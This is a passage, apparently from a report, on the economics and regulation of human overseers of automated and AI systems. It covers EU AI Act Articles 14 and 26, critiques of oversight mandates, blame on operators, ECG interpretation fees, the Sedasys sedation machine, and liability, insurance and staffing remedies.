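Training new overseers pays off only if the employer plans to keep their posts, and some posts lose money. In the worked example of an overseer's value, one post lost $349,750 a year once a model had learned the overseers' judgment. An employer might still keep that post if the law required it, or if having someone in it brought in more than that each year in some way other than catching errors.

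| Reason to keep the post | Does it disappear if the overseer no longer improves results? |
|---|---|
| Catching expensive errors, taking over in emergencies | Yes |
| Legal duty | No, unless the law requires proof that the overseer is effective |
| Liability | Partly, because a court may ask how careful the check was |
| A fee for each check | No, if the payer pays whatever the check finds |
| A condition of insurance | Only if the insurer measures results |
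| A labour contract | Not until the two sides renegotiate it |
| Customers' trust | Only if customers can see the results |

Labour contracts can preserve a job long after the technology that created it has gone. American railways employed firemen to feed coal to steam engines, and union agreements kept firemen on many diesel locomotives, which burn no coal. The unions argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer, so the dispute was partly about whether the job was still needed. In 1963 an arbitration board let the railways eliminate most of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service.

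Customers' trust is an even weaker test of an overseer's work. Experiments suggest that users initially trust an AI system somewhat more when they hear that a person is involved. They usually can't see what that person does, so a careless reviewer may earn a company as much trust as a careful one. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look good, without explaining what effect the person has.

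### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
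- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a general minimum number of overseers. The closest is a rule that, for certain biometric systems, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 does not require a human to be present, only that a human be able to override the system. Article 26 also leaves companies free to organise their own resources. A factory could therefore comply with one overseer for ten production lines, provided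 that person could oversee all ten effectively. Minimum staffing rules for nuclear plants prevent companies from spreading overseers in this way.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act may help employers capture overseers' tacit knowledge. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs could include the human overrides an employer would need to train an AI replacement for the overseer. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but the article gives workers no veto.

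None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I).

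The same regulation narrowed the rules. A system intended only to optimise performance, or to check aspects of quality that don't affect safety, no longer counts as having a safety function. ENEOS's distillation program, if run in Europe, might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery now comes under a separate regulation, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to it by August 2028.

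Older products are also exempt. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy software in 2030 whose design didn't have to meet Article 14.

### Whether such rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Requiring it anyway can do harm, because an agency can then justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work, and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

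Suppose a hospital's doctors get 3% of cases wrong, and a regulator won't let software with a 5% error rate replace them. The hospital adds a reviewer who catches a tenth of the software's errors, which reduces the rate to 4.5%. If the regulator checks only that there is a reviewer, the hospital can replace its doctors with the software, and patients are worse off.

Wilson and colleagues cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, as a rule that could have encouraged this. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The issue also extends to the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government.

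One reply is that Article 14 requires more than Green assumes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with an older EU data protection rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can try to avoid the older rule by adding even a perfunctory human step. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may protect people better than a clerk who approves every decision.

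*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a definition of effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises as four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A refinery operator who can switch a controller to manual has causal power, the ability to change the outcome, but lacks epistemic access if the screen doesn't show the reading that matters. Self-control may fail at the end of a 12-hour night shift. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving as many cases as possible does not have fitting intentions.

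Another reply is that bad oversight is an institutional fault, which better institutions could correct. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and looks for arrangements that don't depend on trusting them. Green's own remedy is similar. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

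Article 14 doesn't clearly require that evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and neglects other causes of over-reliance, including the work setting. It also argues that the duty to make overseers aware of the problem is hard to enforce. A supplier might try to meet that duty with a paragraph in the manual, which seems unlikely to have helped the very experienced radiologists who often followed an AI's wrong suggestions.

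Green's objection therefore applies to any rule that an employer can satisfy by issuing a warning and putting someone on a rota. Whether Article 14 is such a rule will depend on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. If they accept a job description, employers will only have to keep the post filled. Asking what share of planted errors the overseers catch would give employers a reason to keep them competent.

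### Taking the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame the nearest operator for something the operator had little control over. The operator then absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main industrial example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium in the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish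 accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on bad information.

Certification can lead to the same result. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot has failed under the certification, even if hardly anyone could have taken over successfully in that time.

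An employer can benefit from having an overseer to blame even if the overseer prevents no accidents. Suppose an automated plant has one serious accident every ten years, and the company loses $20 million in orders if the public blames the system but $5 million if the public blames an operator. Having an operator to blame is then worth an average of $1.5 million a year, which easily covers the operators' salaries. This benefit gives the company no reason to pay for better displays or more staff, which might even make the operator harder to blame.

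Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, which limits the argument. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so keeping an operator does not protect a company from being sued. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber quickly reached a settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. A supplier may gain more than an employer from keeping an operator, because the operator who takes the blame works for someone else.

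Operators don't always get the blame, either. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its display wrongly showed technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first, investigators had traced them to the machine. Elish also notes that moral crumple zones can arise by accident. None of these cases shows that an employer kept a post to have someone to blame.

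### A fee for reading electrocardiograms

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, since the 1960s. Many machines now print a suggested diagnosis within seconds, but doctors still read the recordings. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays one fee for making the recording and another for interpreting it, but only if a doctor writes the interpretation. The second fee is a political choice as well as a medical one. In 1992 Congress abolished the separate fee for ECGs read as part of an office visit, then restored it in 1994.

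A fee like this can make a loss-making post profitable. The post in the worked example covered 100,000 decisions a year and lost $349,750. If an insurer paid $8 for each review, the employer would collect $800,000 and make a profit of about $450,000, even if the overseers caught no additional errors.

Doctors who check computer readings of ECGs have caught errors. In 1991 Jos Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on 1,220 ECGs from patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed by other means. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly, and the typical cardiologist 76.3%. In 2004 Frank Bogun and colleagues reported on 1,085 patients whose ECG program had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors often treat with blood thinners. The program was wrong about 382 of them. In 92 of those cases the doctor who had ordered the ECG didn't correct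 the mistake, and some of the patients received drugs they didn't need.

Doctors therefore caught about three-quarters of these false alarms, fewer than the phrase "physician-confirmed" might suggest. The 2004 figures don't show how many patients with atrial fibrillation both the program and the doctor missed. Both studies also tested software much older than today's, so they are weaker evidence for the check now than they were then. The fee does not depend on the software's error rate, so hospitals could continue the ECG check without losing money even if it were no longer useful.

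### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine was meant to replace a specialist rather than produce work for one to check. It gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination, and monitored their breathing and responses. The FDA approved it in 2013 for healthy adults. An anaesthesia professional no longer had to sit with the patient but had to be immediately available. Press reports put its cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with as much as $2,000 for an anaesthetist.

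Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the Sedasys sedation machine in 2016 because of poor sales. Anaesthetists had campaigned against it, and it was limited to lighter sedation than they could provide, while some doctors and patients prefer deeper sedation. Payment rules probably also hurt sales. At the time, Medicare's fee for a colonoscopy already included moderate sedation by the examining doctor's own team, while an anaesthetist could bill separately. A clinic that bought Sedasys would therefore have paid for the machine, and much of the saving would have gone to the insurer.

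Poor sales fit all of these explanations, so the case can't show that payment alone kept anaesthetists in the room. It does show that a regulator's approval and a much lower price are not enough to eliminate a job. ECG software made a paid task quicker for the doctors who billed for it, whereas Sedasys could have taken a paid task away from anaesthetists.

### When dropping the check pays

Employers can also drop overseers who are worth keeping. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company can rationally use AI without checking its work, because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output meets every measured target and the damage stays hidden at first.

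Suppose a company worth $200 million runs a chemical plant where a major accident would do $1 billion of damage. Operators cost $1.5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. Without them, the expected damage rises by $4 million a year. But the company can't lose more than the $200 million it is worth, so its own expected loss rises by only $800,000. Dropping the operators therefore saves the company an average of $700,000 a year and costs everyone else $3.2 million.

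The company's managers could know all these figures and still make that choice, because they would probably have moved to other jobs before any accident happened. The incentive is much weaker where failures are frequent and the company pays for them itself, as when a factory has to replace faulty parts under warranty.

### Changing the employer's calculation

Proposed remedies affect different parts of this sum. In the table, the company saves $1.5 million a year by dropping the operators, except where a remedy changes that figure.

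| Measure | Yearly saving from dropping the operators | Yearly cost to the company of dropping them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | Drops them |
| Liability for all damage, with proof that it can pay | $1.5 million | $4 million | Keeps them |
| Full insurance, priced by risk | $1.5 million | $4 million | Keeps them |
| Full insurance at a flat price | $1.5 million | $0 | Drops them |
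| Staffing floor | None, while it obeys the law | Not applicable | Keeps them |
| Tax cut worth 10% of staffing costs | $1.35 million | $0.8 million | Drops them |

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. A liable company could go bankrupt before paying, so the rules must also require proof of funds or insurance. Someone also has to establish what caused the harm and who controlled the system. Utah's draft law on clinical AI addresses this problem by allowing malpractice claims against whoever controls a system that works without meaningful review.

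Insurance helps only if the premium reflects the risk. With a flat premium, the company would no longer lose even its own $200 million in an accident, so it would have less reason to keep its operators than with no insurance. But accidents this rare are hard to price. Over ten years, an insurer could expect one accident among 100 similar plants with operators and five without them, so it might take a decade to see a clear difference. In the meantime, the insurer might only check that someone is on each shift, which would reward employers for filling the post whether or not the person was competent.

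Catalini and colleagues also expect suppliers to sell insured outcomes, an arrangement they call Liability-as-a-Service. The supplier would guarantee the result and pay if it was wrong. The supplier would then decide whether to use human overseers, and it could employ a central team to check many customers' systems. A supplier with enough money to honour the guarantee would have good reason to find out which checks worked, but the customer's own overseers could still lose their jobs.

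A staffing floor is the easiest of these measures to enforce, because an inspector can count people. It also works when nobody can estimate the risk. But it keeps overseers in their jobs whether or not they improve results, and doesn't by itself keep them competent.

Paid practice time helps overseers stay competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) says that overseers maintain their competence by doing work that AI now does instead. Suppose practice adds 5%, or $75,000 a year, to the cost of the chemical plant's operators. The benefit to society exceeds this cost if practice reduces the remaining chance of an accident by more than 7.5%. The company bears only a fifth of the damage, so it would need a reduction of more than 37.5%. An employer may therefore refuse to pay for practice that would benefit society, even if the law makes it keep the operators, so a staffing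 floor works better with a practice requirement.

The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), from an American economic policy group, recommends nine measures to promote AI that makes human skills more valuable. Several would affect an employer's decision about an existing post:

- **Tax.** Companies would face more similar marginal tax rates on hiring and training people as on buying equipment and software. In the example, a tax change alone would have to cut the cost of the operators by nearly half to save their posts. It could make more difference where the decision was close.
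- "**Expertise theft**." Workers would get more legal control over how others use their skills, an aim shared with collective ownership of work data. If the company had to pay its operators more than $700,000 a year to use a model trained on their decisions, replacing them would no longer pay. This would not help where a supplier had built the model from other data.
- **Worker voice.** Formal ways for workers to give their views could bring out risks that managers had missed. They would change the decision only if managers acted on what they heard, or if the workers could block it.
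- **Licensing.** Looser rules would let more people use AI to do work now reserved for licensed experts. That could make a check cheap enough to keep, at the expense of the experts' pay. It would also weaken staffing floors that depend on licensed staff.

The other five measures are a focus on health care and education, more AI expertise in government, research grants, prize competitions and stronger competition between technology companies. These would influence which tools companies develop but wouldn't change the cost of keeping an existing post. They could still help overseers keep their jobs by making them better at the work, for instance if a grant paid for a display that let operators catch errors they now miss. The Hamilton Project argues that companies currently see more profit in automating expertise than in making it more valuable, so such tools may be slow to appear without public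 money.
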